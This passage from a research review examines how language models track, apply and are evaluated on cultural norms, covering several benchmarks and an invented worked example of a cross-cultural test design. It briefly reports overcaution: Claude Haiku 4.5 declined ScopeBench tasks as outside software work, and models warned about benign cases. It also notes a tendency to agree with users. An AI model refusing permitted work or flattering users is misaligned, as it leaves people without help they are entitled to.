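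A model could also have stored a country's history but fail to retrieve it when the prompt only mentions a year, as Daryani and colleagues point out. When they added the year of the latest survey to the prompt, accuracy hardly changed. That was a weak test, because models probably answer for a recent year anyway when the prompt gives no date.

Giving models the history directly seems to help them track change. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, trained models on WVS answers from 51 demographic groups in China and the United States, such as middle-aged American women with higher education and a medium income. The models predicted a group's answer in the next wave from its answer in the previous one. A fuller version also gave them major events from the years in between. Predictions improved over a plain baseline by up to 31% on questions used in training and up to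 34% on new questions.

The result is consistent with models lacking dated information. But the models had to predict only each group's most common answer, which can easily stay the same between waves. A model that copied the previous wave's answer would then be right much of the time without understanding change. A stricter test would count only the cases where the most common answer changed.

The published results therefore rule out simple versions of these explanations, but they don't show how much each one contributes. To separate them, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same text, one with the year attached to every document and one without. If the copy trained with years estimated changes much better, the lack of dates in training text would be a large part of the problem.

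### Do models hold norms in place?

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) worried that models will slow social change as well as fail to track it, which they called value lock-in. For example, writers used to refer to a doctor as "he" by default, and many now write "she" or "they". A model trained on the older text would keep producing "he", and people who used it might pick up the habit again. Their writing would then become training data for the next model. The researchers concluded that developers must keep updating models with new text, unless a model is meant to represent one community at one time. They cited evidence that models did worse on text written after their training period, and that new data helped but increasing model size alone did not.

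Lock-in requires a model to present old norms as current ones and people to follow it. Failure to track change is not in itself evidence of this, because a model could describe today's norms correctly without any information about 2003. Models look less likely to present old norms as current than they did in 2021, because companies now replace them often. For example, the two GPT models that Eriksson and colleagues tested are dated seven months apart.

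The evidence is better for the second condition, that models influence people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which people's views on policy issues shifted after they wrote with the help of an opinionated model. In another experiment, short conversations with a model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But that model moved people away from views they already held rather than holding those views in place.

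Tomašev and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how lock-in could happen when everyone has a personal assistant. At each step, a person's values V move a share w of the way towards E, the values that best suit current conditions, and a share α of the way towards M, the assistant's picture of that person. M in turn moves a share λ of the way towards V. The full model adds random variation and influence from friends. Without them, if conditions change at a steady rate v, their equations imply that people's values settle at this distance behind:

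E − V = (v / w) · (1 + α / λ)

If α is 0.1 and the assistant learns slowly, with λ at 0.05, people trail three times as far behind as they would without assistants. If λ is 0.5, they trail only 20% further behind. An assistant that never updates would hold people back more and more as conditions changed. The researchers reached a similar conclusion from simulations and recommend assistants that adapt as their users change.

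This shows what lock-in would depend on, but the equations assume that assistants pull people towards their own past values. Only data on real users could show whether they do. The model also treats some values as the best fit for current conditions, and that fit would be hard to measure for something like forms of address.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) combines simulations of the feedback loop with an analysis of WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. The range of concepts in the conversations narrowed around the release of new model versions, which the researchers say partly supports the hypothesis. However, the range could also have narrowed because the new versions attracted different users or because people used them for different tasks. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't show that norms have stopped changing. Nobody has yet shown that a society's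 manners changed more slowly because its people used chatbots.

For norm-annotated dialogue, old labels may be a more immediate problem than old web text. A company can train each new model on recent text and still reuse a dataset from 2023 to teach it social norms or to test it on them. If norms have changed since then, the dataset would penalise answers that reflect the current ones.

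## Whether knowledge of norms shows in replies to users

A model can correctly identify violations of a norm and still break that norm in a reply. For example, it might label making an excuse to a senior colleague as a violation, then draft an apology for Mina that opens by blaming the server. Mina sees only the draft, so the model's score on questions about norms matters to her only if it predicts whether the model's drafts follow them.

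Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPEBENCH*, tested whether one basic kind of knowledge, whom a norm applies to, shows in models' behaviour. They compared how 21 models classify norms with how the same models respond to false claims about those norms, and found no relationship. However, their measure of behaviour is less like a reply to a user than it first appears.

### Three mistakes about whom a norm applies to

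ScopeBench has 3,323 norms, each labelled "universal" or "specific". The 975 universal norms, such as the ban on torture, come from AI safety and ethics benchmarks, human-rights treaties, medical ethics codes and theories of values. The 2,348 specific norms cover 49 countries and come from a survey of residents and from older datasets. One is the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, which resembles a funeral rite.

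A model can make three mistakes about a norm's reach:

- It can apply a local norm to everyone ("scope inflation"), for example by telling a Brazilian family that nobody should ever stand chopsticks in rice.
- It can treat a universal norm as local ("scope deflation"), for example by describing the ban on torture as a European custom.
- It can assign a norm to the wrong country ("scope displacement"), for example by warning a visitor to Japan not to give a man a green hat. The taboo is Chinese, and the hat suggests that his partner is unfaithful.

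The table shows how often models made each mistake in the four tasks. It leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5, which often declined to take part and replied that it was designed for software work.

| Task | What the model does | Local norm applied to everyone | Universal norm treated as local | Wrong country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Labels a norm universal or specific | 1–8% | 0–70% | Not tested |
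| Multiple choice | Picks one of four countries, "universal" or "none of the above" | 2–13% | 1–22% | 13–32% |
| Yes or no | Answers separately for each country whether the norm is specific to it | 4–33% | 0–2% | 34–65% (said no to the right country) |
| Statement check | Assesses a statement that contains the mistake | 4–17% | 48–87% | 44–71% |

The most common mistake depended on the form of the question. In the classification task, 14 of the 21 models were more likely to treat a universal norm as local than to do the opposite. GPT-4.1 treated 70% of the universal norms as local in this task, but 20% of the same norms in the multiple-choice task. In the yes-or-no task, all 21 models were more likely to apply a local norm too widely.

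Part of this reversal comes from the scoring. The yes-or-no task has no "universal" option, so Liang and colleagues count a "yes" for any of three wrong countries as applying a local norm to everyone. Some models also answer "yes" more readily than others. Llama 4 Maverick answered "yes" for a wrong country on 33% of the specific norms and "no" for the right country on 34%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 4% and 65%. The difference may be only because Sonnet tends to answer "no".

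Models mostly confused countries in the same region. In the yes-or-no task, every model answered yes for a wrong country from the same region more often than for either of two distant ones. In the multiple-choice task, Liang and colleagues report that 13 of the 21 models chose the neighbour more often than the two distant countries combined. Per country, their figures show that all 21 models chose the neighbour more often, by a factor of 1.8 to 3.5. Some of these mistakes may be correct answers, since neighbours share customs. The rule about chopsticks, for instance, also holds in Japan.

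### Classification scores and harmful replies

For the statement check, GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements, each meant to contain one of the three mistakes. The models had to classify each statement as culturally accurate or inaccurate and explain why. GPT-5.5 then labeled each response appropriate, evasive or harmful. A response counted as harmful if it accepted the statement, or if it identified a mistake but added more wrong information.

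The share of harmful responses ranged from 29% for o3-mini to 51% for DeepSeek-V3. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have had the lowest share, 25%, but only because it evaded a fifth of the statements.

Classification accuracy did not predict these rates; the correlation across the 21 models was 0.09. Six Llama and Mistral models classified at least 97% of the norms correctly, yet 40% to 42% of their responses to the statements were harmful. GPT-4.1 had the lowest classification accuracy, 77%, and 38% of its responses were harmful.

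With so few models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. The comparison also mixes different mistakes, because some statements name the wrong country, a mistake that classification doesn't include. Universal norms alone allow a fairer comparison. For these, the correlation between classifying a norm as local and accepting statements that treat it as local is about −0.02, calculated from the published figures, so the mixture of mistakes doesn't explain the missing relationship.

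### What the harmful rate measures

In the statement check, the model reads a sentence and marks it "Accurate" or "Inaccurate". No user asks for help, so this is a second test of knowledge in a different form, though Liang and colleagues say that it puts the model in the position of an adviser whom a real user relies on. A model that wrongly marks a sentence about torture as accurate has not encouraged anyone to commit torture, and might never do so in a conversation.

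Some of the statements meant to be false may also be true. To make a universal norm look local, GPT-5.5 had to present it as if it came from, or was unique to, one culture. Suppose it wrote, "In Finland, people believe that nobody should be tortured." This is true, and misleads only readers who infer that people elsewhere disagree. A claim that everyone on Earth must follow a Chinese table rule, however, is plainly false. This difference could explain much of why 48–87% of responses to the first kind of statement were harmful, compared with 4–17% for the second. Moving the chopsticks rule from China to Japan also produces a true statement.

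The task includes no true statements, so a model that called everything inaccurate would look fairly safe, and one that tends to agree with its users would look dangerous, even if both knew the same norms. Adding a true statement for each false one would separate knowledge of norms from the tendency to agree.

Because GPT-5.5 both wrote the statements and judged the replies, Liang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of people and other models. On 200 replies, Cohen's kappa between its verdicts and people's was 0.72, and 0.80 for the harmful category. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok-3 judge 500 replies from each of the 21 models. Both judges' rankings of the models correlated with GPT-5.5's at 0.94 or more, and no model's share of replies judged harmful changed by more than 5.8 percentage points. Grok-3 is the best check because its developer, xAI, made none of the models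 being judged.

The re-judging answers the objection about favouritism, but it can't show whether the statements were false, because the instructions told each judge that the statement contained a deliberate error and what kind it was. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single model wrote all the statements.

ScopeBench is entirely in English. The stated purpose is to compare models' knowledge of cultures without also testing their command of, say, Burmese. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the results don't show how the models would answer someone who writes in Burmese.

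Liang and colleagues base the "universal" label on the position that certain protections bind everyone, whatever the local custom, though they accept that some philosophical and legal traditions dispute this. They appeal to ratified treaties, but human-rights instruments supply only 176 of the 975 universal norms, while AI safety and ethics benchmarks supply 647. The classification prompt also defines "universal" differently, as applying broadly across most human societies. A model could treat the right to a fair trial as binding on every government and still label it "specific" because many societies have done without it. That label would be defensible as a description of custom but wrong as a claim about obligation.

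The labels are clearer than real norms usually are, because the researchers dropped nearly a quarter of their 4,345 candidate norms when annotators could not agree. Many of the dropped norms, such as customs of hospitality or respect for family, combined a widespread value with a local form, as norms of conversation often do.

### Replies to people who want help

An older benchmark, *SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to testing advice. It contains 2,342 queries about norms and laws in 50 countries. Each describes a situation and ends with a question, and the right kind of reply depends on the situation.

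| Situation | Expected reply |
|---|---|
| Someone breaks a norm of the place named | Answer, and point out the norm |
| The behaviour would break norms in some places, but the user names none | Cover the places where it would cause trouble |
| The user compares two groups' rules or imposes one group's rules on another | Decline to answer directly |
| Nobody breaks a norm | Help without a warning |

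The last row supplies the comparison that ScopeBench lacks, because a model that warns about everything will get these queries wrong. Models may be over-cautious in this way, since *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that people were often more flexible than models in everyday cases involving autonomy, privacy or practicality. But SafeWorld treats every norm as belonging to a place, so it can't show whether a model knows which norms apply to everyone.

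The 11 models in the original study gave the expected kind of reply 27% to 30% of the time, while choosing at random among the four kinds would give 25%. GPT-4-turbo did so 29% of the time, although it had written the norms behind the queries. Its replies mentioned 38% of the relevant norms. When Yin and colleagues put the correct norms in its prompt, it mentioned 51% of them but chose the expected kind of reply only 33% of the time, so its main difficulty was evidently something other than knowing the norms.

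Deciding what to do with a norm seems to be a partly separate skill from knowing it, and a dataset of "adhered" and "violated" labels doesn't teach that skill. Yin and colleagues trained a small model to prefer good replies to bad ones. The model chose the expected kind of reply 52% of the time when the bad examples were the wrong kind of reply, but 39% when they cited the wrong norm.

These models are two years old, so the levels are weak evidence about current ones. The expected replies are also debatable. Someone about to move from Egypt to Japan might reasonably want to compare the two countries' customs, and would find a refusal unhelpful.

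*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) turned the norms in NormAd into open-ended requests and found far fewer bad replies. Depending on the conditions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies violated a norm 4% to 7% of the time, GPT-4o's 11% to 15% and Gemini 2 Flash's 16% to 23%. Naming the country in the request clearly helped only Gemini, and only with norms between people. No human experts checked the model that judged the replies, so these rates are rough. Still, the gap between 4% and ScopeBench's 51% suggests that the rate of bad replies depends at least as much on the test as on the model.

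Cheng and colleagues also separate norms that a chatbot should know about from norms that it should follow itself. A rule about tipping waiters matters only for the chatbot's advice, while the Canadian norm against raising someone's wealth or politics uninvited also applies to its own conversation. A model could explain that norm correctly and still break it when talking to a user.

### Why a known norm goes missing

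A model may be able to infer where a user lives and state what people do there, but not apply this when it replies. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested this with units of measurement, for which each country has a clear right answer. For example, a user might mention a French shop and then ask about the temperature in a picture. After two clues like the shop, models almost always identified the user's country, but they still often answered in the wrong unit. When prompted to work out the user's background before answering, the best models used the right unit as reliably as they identified the country.

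Choosing Celsius is much simpler than choosing how to apologise, but the experiment shows that a model's replies can fail to reflect even what it certainly knows. It also suggests an easy remedy.

That remedy helped less in *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026), which uses questions about health. It has 60 characters from six cultures, each of whom follows some of their culture's norms and avoids others. The characters reveal these preferences indirectly over 18 earlier conversations, for example by deferring to elders. The model then answers a medical question, and a judge checks whether the reply suits each of the character's preferences.

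| What GPT-5.2 had to work with | Norms the character follows: reply suits them | Norms the character avoids: reply suits them |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| Earlier conversations, and a prompt to look for cultural clues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| A direct statement of the character's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

The last column shows how little the model adapted. A reply that ignores culture suits about half of the norms a character avoids, and the model did barely better when it knew the character. Even with a direct statement, its replies met fewer than a quarter of the norms that the character does follow. By contrast, recent models given a rule usually judged NormAd's stories correctly. Judging someone else's behaviour against a rule seems much easier than writing a reply that respects several rules at once.

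The low percentages may be inaccurate. GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier conversations, wrote the checklists and scored the replies. Its scores matched those of two human annotators only 64% and 62% of the time, while the annotators matched each other 74% of the time. The increase from 3.5% to 22.2% is more trustworthy than either figure alone, because the same judge scored both.

Replies often fail by leaving out the customary behaviour. Arif and colleagues examined 60 pieces of advice that only partly matched a documented custom. Of these, 36 were accurate about the country but omitted the behaviour itself, such as a gesture or a phrase, 14 mentioned it as one option among several, and 8 recommended something else. An employee in Seoul could therefore get a page of accurate advice on respect for seniors without being told which verb ending to use.

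### Conversations of several turns

People seldom explain everything in their first message. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test to allow for this. It covers ten countries in East and Southeast Asia and 58 groups within them, such as Malaysian Chinese people who follow Taoist and Buddhist traditions. GPT-5 mini plays a user who reveals the situation gradually, and the assistant has to infer what would be unacceptable. In one conversation, a father booking a hotel room for a wedding tea ceremony has to remind the assistant that burning incense raises a question of fire safety.

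Each of 18 assistants took part in 14,610 conversations, half in English and half in a local language. On average, they broke none of the listed taboos or safety rules in 81% of conversations. Mistral Small had the lowest share, at 68%, and GPT-5.4 the highest, at 91%. Some of the rules, such as not recommending a bribe, have little to do with manners.

GPT-5 mini was also the judge, and it gave its own replies the highest average quality score. Tan and colleagues compared its scores with those of 42 annotators from the relevant regions, who rated 1,250 conversations. Its scores fell within one point of the annotators' consensus 90% of the time, compared with 88% for pairs of annotators, but one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale. The assistant in the annotated conversations also had extra guidance, so they probably contained fewer of the bad replies that are most important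 for testing a judge.

Gemini models scored 0.10 to 0.25 points higher in local languages than in English, while DeepSeek V3.1 scored lower. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 27,860 conversations with perfect scores, but its average rose by only 0.07 points in English and 0.09 in local languages.

### Assistants in real use

No published field study appears to have followed users of a deployed assistant in several countries and tested whether its replies suited local norms. The closest is Anthropic's 2026 analysis of conversations with its assistant, Claude, in 20 languages. It covers more than 300,000 conversations from two weeks in May (Tran, 2026, *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*). Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi, followed by Arabic, according to The Decoder, and was more inclined to question assumptions and correct details in English and Russian.

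Claude's manner therefore varies with the language, but the analysis doesn't show whether the variation is appropriate. Arabic speakers might welcome the extra warmth or find it excessive. People may also ask Claude for different kinds of help in different languages, and a request for comfort calls for more warmth than a request for code.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) reports data by country on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal matters made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country. The share of conversations in which users express themselves grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more over three years. Manners probably matter more in these conversations than in requests for facts. The researchers classified what people use ChatGPT for, not how well its replies fit local norms, but the same kind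 of data could be used to study that if people from each country rated the replies.

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) found, in an experiment with Japanese and American participants, that users often don't correct a draft that doesn't suit their culture. Participants wrote professional emails in their own languages, some starting with an AI draft in the other culture's style. The more explicit draft shifted Japanese writers away from their usual style, and the more indirect one shifted Americans away from theirs by about as much.

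## How to design a test that shows where transfer fails

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a model on norm-annotated dialogue from some societies and tests it on dialogue from another, although the methods already exist. The main difficulty is interpreting the result. If accuracy falls, the model may handle the language badly, the labels may be out of date, the norms may differ, or the raters may disagree among themselves. The five steps below help to separate these causes, and a team could apply them to any such dataset.

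All five use the same invented example, and all its figures are made up. A team has dialogues from twelve countries, three in each of four regions. It trains a violation detector, a model that decides whether the last turn of a dialogue breaks a norm, on the dialogues from every country except Malaysia. The detector then correctly labels 80% of new dialogues from the eleven "home" countries, but only 70% of Malaysian ones.

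### Step 1: Hold out societies, then regions

Most teams test a model on a random share of their data. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023), which deals with geographical data, explains that this overstates the model's performance because it puts close neighbours in both the training and test sets. The remedy is to set aside whole blocks of data for testing, and for norms the obvious block is all the data from one society.

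Dialogues written from the same rule are also similar to each other, so the team should hold out whole rules too, as Zhang and colleagues did. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) suggests that this matters a great deal, because models trained on survey answers did worse on new questions than on new countries. A team that holds out Malaysia but tests on rules from the training data will therefore probably overestimate transfer. Holding out China from NormGenesis would leave near-copies of the Chinese rules in the training data, because Hong and colleagues matched them to the Korean rules. In the example, Malaysians write both the rules and the dialogues.

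The drop from 80% to 70% could simply mean that the Malaysian dialogues are harder. To check, the team trains a second detector on all twelve countries, using the same total number of dialogues as the first, and tests it on the same Malaysian dialogues. If it gets 79% right, leaving Malaysia out of the training data accounts for nine of the ten points.

The team then also removes Malaysia's neighbours in the dataset, Indonesia and Thailand, and accuracy in Malaysia falls to 65%. The detector had evidently learned something useful from those two countries' data. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, found that location and shared ancestry (measured by how closely related the nations' languages are) often explain more than half of the variation between nations in development and values.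 For cultural tightness, ancestry mattered but location did not, so the test's regions may need to group Australia with Britain instead of Indonesia.

*Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) warns that holding out a region can also make a model look worse than it will be in use, if the model only has to fill gaps between places it already covers. The team should therefore report both the 70%, which applies to a country whose neighbours are in the data, and the 65%, which applies to a country in a region with no data.

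After repeating this for every country, the team may want to know whether the gap is larger in, say, poorer countries. Twelve countries are too few to tell, and related countries don't count as separate evidence. In simulations with strong regional clustering, Claessens and colleagues found that ordinary regression falsely detected relationships up to 77% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%.

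### How many dialogues the test needs

The team also has to rule out chance. By convention, a test should have 80% power, meaning that it detects a real drop four times out of five, and a 5% level, meaning that it reports a drop or rise one time in twenty when there is none. With accuracy p₁ at home, p₂ in the held-out society and their average p̄, the number of dialogues needed in each group is:

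n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 80% and 70%, this gives (1.20 + 0.51)² / 0.01, or about 293 dialogues per group. The team in the example uses 300. With 100 per group, the smallest drop it could reliably detect would be about 18 points, from 80% to 62%. It would miss a real ten-point drop nearly two-thirds of the time.

Comparing two detectors takes fewer dialogues if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose that on 15% of the dialogues, the detector trained with Malaysian data is right and the one trained without it is wrong, and that the reverse is true on 5%. About 155 Malaysian dialogues are then enough to detect the ten-point difference in accuracy.

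The formula assumes the dialogues are independent, which is untrue if many come from one rule. NormGenesis has 30 dialogues per rule. If the detector's results on dialogues from the same rule have a correlation of just 0.05, the team needs 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45 times as many dialogues, or about 718 per group. Writing one dialogue for each of 300 rules therefore gives much more evidence than writing 30 for each of ten.

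Testing all twelve countries at the 5% level gives about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% by twelve limits that chance to at most 5% but raises the number of dialogues needed to about 514 per group.

### Step 2: Vary language and society separately

The Malaysian dialogues are in Malay, so the detector may have trouble with the language and not the norms. Bilingual Malaysians therefore write an English version of each one, and other Malaysians label it. The team also has 300 American dialogues put into Malay. The detector gets these results:

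| | In English | In Malay |
|---|---|---|
| American dialogues | 80% | 79% |
| Malaysian dialogues | 71% | 70% |

Changing the society lowers the score by nine points in either language, while changing the language lowers it by one. If weak Malay were the problem, both figures in the right-hand column would be low and both in the left-hand column would be high.

The versions will never match perfectly. Malay has several words for "I" and "you" that differ in politeness, so anyone translating an American dialogue has to choose among them, and the wrong choice adds a violation that wasn't in the English. Raters need to check the new versions for added violations.

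Eriksson and colleagues crossed languages with societies in this way when they had models estimate survey ratings. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic mistakes in models' stories, ideas and advice, partly shares this design. It covers South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh in both English and the local language, with 150 responses for each combination. Responses for Bangladesh contained 1,734 mistakes in Bengali and 815 in English, while those for South Korea contained 1,107 in Korean and 1,009 in English. Most of the mistakes people found in the Bengali responses were linguistic rather than cultural. Someone who saw only the local-language results might have concluded that the models were far less accurate about Bangladesh than about South Korea.

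The effect of the instructions' wording can also be mistaken for an effect of culture. Nguyen (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed a dozen models on a map of countries' values and found that changing only the tone of the prompt could move a model as far as real countries are from each other. In ScopeBench, the form of the question changed which mistake was most common. The team should repeat the test for every cell of the table with several wordings and report how much the results vary.

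### Translated or locally written dialogues

Translating existing dialogues is the easiest way to fill such a table, but it may produce conversations that nobody would have. Vasselli, Kardinata and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative, Dialogue Act Script, in *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting*. A language model reduces each turn to what it does, such as "inform: the restaurant is famous for its margaritas". The model then replaces details that don't fit the new culture, changing the margaritas to Negronis for Italy, and writes a new dialogue from the result.

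The researchers applied this to 80 everyday English conversations and compared the results with professional translations. For each language, two native speakers chose which version felt more culturally Italian, German or Chinese.

| Language | Preferred the regenerated dialogue | Preferred the translation | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 85% | 3% | 12% |
| German | 72% | 2% | 26% |
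| Chinese | 69% | 9% | 22% |

Some of this preference probably has nothing to do with culture. The English originals came from websites for language learners and contained awkward passages, which a faithful translator keeps and GPT-4o smooths over. When Vasselli and colleagues translated the scripts back into English, raters tended to prefer them to the originals. But the full method also beat a single prompt that told the same model to translate and adapt, so GPT-4o's smoother writing can't explain the whole preference.

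A model that regenerates a dialogue may smooth out rudeness as if it were clumsy writing, which can remove the norm violation being tested. Regenerated dialogues therefore need new labels from local raters, even if the plot hasn't changed.

The method keeps what each turn does, so an apology with an excuse remains an apology with an excuse. This makes it useful for step 2, where the situation has to stay the same across languages. It can't show what Malaysians would talk about or whether they would offer the excuse at all, so Malaysians have to write dialogues themselves. Vasselli and colleagues cite an earlier study in which native speakers also preferred dialogues that people wrote from outlines to professional translations. The team's main figure of 70% should come from the locally written dialogues, with matched versions used only to separate the effects of language from those of society.

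### Step 3: Date the labels and repeat them

If the home labels dated from 2023 and the Malaysian ones from 2026, the ten-point gap would mix a difference between places with a difference between years. For each label, the team should record the date, the rater's age and how it recruited the rater.

To measure change, the team sets aside 300 home dialogues and has new raters label them every two or three years. The new raters may give different answers because norms have changed or because they are stricter than the earlier raters. Eriksson and colleagues note this weakness in the comparison of the GSEN with the 2000–2003 survey.

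Anchor items help to separate the two. These are dialogues about norms that the team has good reason to think are stable, and every group of raters judges them alongside the rest. If raters score appropriateness on a scale, the calculation is:

Norm change = (new − old average for the sample) − (new − old average for the anchors)

In the example, the sample's average rating rises by 0.4 points between 2023 and 2026. The anchor ratings rise by 0.3 points, so most of the increase comes from the new raters being more lenient. Only the remaining 0.1 points could reflect a change in norms.

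The anchors should be mildly rude behaviours whose ratings have held steady in the past. Extreme cases don't work because everyone gives the lowest rating to something like shouting abuse at a grieving colleague, so lenient and strict raters look the same. Talking and bargaining may be good places to look for anchors, since they hardly moved on average in the twenty-year comparison. The team should use several dozen anchors and drop any that move differently from the others, since the norm behind them may have changed. If all the anchor norms loosened together, the team would mistake the change for lenient raters.

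A further check is to ask some of the original raters again. If their answers have changed, people are changing their minds. If their answers are the same, but new raters who are the age the original raters were in the first survey answer differently, a younger generation has brought different norms.

The detector scores 79% on the home dialogues with their 2026 labels and 80% with their old labels, so outdated labels explain at most about one point of the gap.

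### Step 4: Choose items whose correct label differs

Most everyday norms are widely shared, so a detector can do well in a new society using only norms it learned elsewhere. To check whether this detector does so, the team also has raters in the eleven home countries label the 300 Malaysian dialogues. The Malaysian majority gives the same label as the majority of home countries for 240 dialogues and the opposite label for the other 60. These contested items might include Mina's remark about the server.

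The detector gets 192 of the 240 shared items right, or 80%, the same as in its home culture. It gets only 18 of the 60 contested items right, or 30%, so the whole drop comes from those items. A detector that applied the usual norm everywhere with 80% accuracy would still get 20% of the contested items right, because its mistakes would happen to match the Malaysian labels. The 30% is therefore only slightly better than the score of a detector with no information about Malaysia.

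The team might never have noticed the drop if contested items had made up 5% of the test instead of 20%. A detector with no knowledge of Malaysia would then have scored 77% overall, and detecting that three-point drop from 80% would have taken about 2,900 dialogues per group.

Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a test around this distinction in *Jury Duty*, using images of food, clothing and buildings instead of dialogues. Five American and five Chinese raters each rated 626 images on a five-point scale. Both groups clearly liked 227 images and clearly disliked 39, which left 360 contested. Raters within each group largely agreed, but the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12, so a single average of all ten raters would have described neither group.

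To find contested items, it is safer to have raters in each country label the dialogues without seeing anyone else's answer. Liang and colleagues showed raters norms already marked "universal" or "culturally specific" and asked whether they agreed, which encourages people to say yes. A second group of Malaysians should also confirm the contested labels, because a dialogue on which Malaysians are evenly split can get either label by chance.

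With sixty items, the 30% could also be off by about 12 points either way. The team could write more contested dialogues, but it would then have to report their score separately, because contested dialogues alone don't show how often a detector errs in ordinary conversation.

To find out what the detector lacks, the team can also state the local rule, as Rao and colleagues did. If this raises the detector's accuracy on contested items from 30% to 78%, the detector lacks information about Malaysian norms but can apply them once they are stated.

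### Step 5: Compare with baselines and a ceiling

A team can't judge whether 70% accuracy is good without knowing how a much simpler method would score. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models to predict individual people's answers to WVS questions in 63 countries. They compared the models' accuracy with that of simple statistical methods, including predicting the most common answer among people with the same background. The models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best of these methods.

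For norms, the first baseline is the average of the other societies' ratings. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models already tend toward such an average, with their descriptions of different countries' values clustering around a global one. The team has to leave Malaysia's own ratings out of the baseline, or it will include some of the data it is meant to predict.

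The second baseline is the nearest training society. One way to choose it is with an index of cultural distance between countries, which *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* describes. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* reports that the index's creators adapted a measure of genetic distance and applied it to WVS answers from 170,247 people in 85 nations. But people in two countries can hold similar views on God and divorce and still apologise differently, so a small pilot in which raters from several countries label the same few dozen dialogues is probably a better guide.

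The ceiling on a model's score is how well local raters agree. The team should estimate it by comparing the majority labels of two separate groups of Malaysians. A single rater's accuracy is too low a ceiling, because a good model can predict the majority view better than most individuals can. Eriksson and colleagues similarly split each society's GSEN participants in half. They calculated that even a model that predicted every society's true average exactly would reach a between-society correlation of only 0.90 with the survey. NormGenesis has only two Chinese raters, too few for such a split.

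The results for the 300 Malaysian dialogues are:

| Source of the label | Matches the Malaysian majority |
|---|---|
| The detector | 70% |
| Majority of the eleven home countries | 80% |
| Majority of raters in Indonesia | 86% |
| A second group of Malaysians | 93% |

Malaysians largely agree with one another, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the gap. The detector does worse than both baselines. Part of this shortfall is its ordinary error rate, which it also has in the cultures it was built for. The rest comes from judging Malaysians by other countries' norms. A few hundred labels for contested Malaysian cases might correct that. Until the team has those labels, having the detector treat Malaysia like Indonesia would probably help a little.

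The limit that human disagreement sets on a model's score can differ greatly between places. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had people from five African communities rate AI-generated stories about their cultures. Agreement was 0.81 among Hausa raters and 0.33 among Xichangana raters, where 1 is perfect agreement. The same model score could therefore be close to the limit in one community and far below it in another.

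### Whether a model can replace the local raters

Local raters are the most expensive part of the procedure, so teams will want to use a model judge instead. In the example, this would hide most of the drop in accuracy. Suppose the judge labels the Malaysian dialogues as the majority of home countries would. Its labels match the detector's on the 192 shared items that the detector got right and the 42 contested items that it got wrong. The detector's accuracy then appears to be 234 out of 300, or 78%, and the drop appears to be two points instead of ten.

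Real model judges have similar weaknesses. For *JuICE*, 44 people from the four countries marked mistakes in models' responses. One response described jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where people associate the scent with funerals. No model judge caught more than 48% of the marked mistakes. The judges were better at spotting wrong facts than missing essentials, and even the strongest caught less than a third of these omissions. They would probably also fail to notice when an apology lacks the expected phrase.

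Judges can also be too generous. The six models that Lee and colleagues tested gave one of the two lowest ratings only 6% to 16% of the time. On images that Americans rated that low, the models gave such ratings 10% to 24% of the time, and telling them to answer as Americans raised this to 27% at most. Their ratings of Chinese images were closer to Chinese raters' ratings, but largely because those raters were more lenient. A team that saw only the agreement figures might think the judges favoured Chinese taste. Showing the judges examples of human ratings didn't help. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group of raters separately.

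A judge's performance also depends on the task and the language. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges only had to decide whether a model had complied with a request or refused it, and they usually matched human annotators more than 85% of the time, though less often in Igbo. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) used a judge for harder questions. On two of the four criteria, the judge's average score was about ten times the human annotator's, and weighted kappa was about 0.1, barely above chance. Yet on one of these criteria, the two scores were within a point of each other 88% of the time, so frequent agreement within a point doesn't show that a judge is reliable.

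*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether people evaluated at least some of the data in each language. For norms, the human-evaluated sample should come from each society and include many items on which countries disagree, because an LLM judge that follows the majority of countries will look reliable on the rest.

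### What the procedure costs

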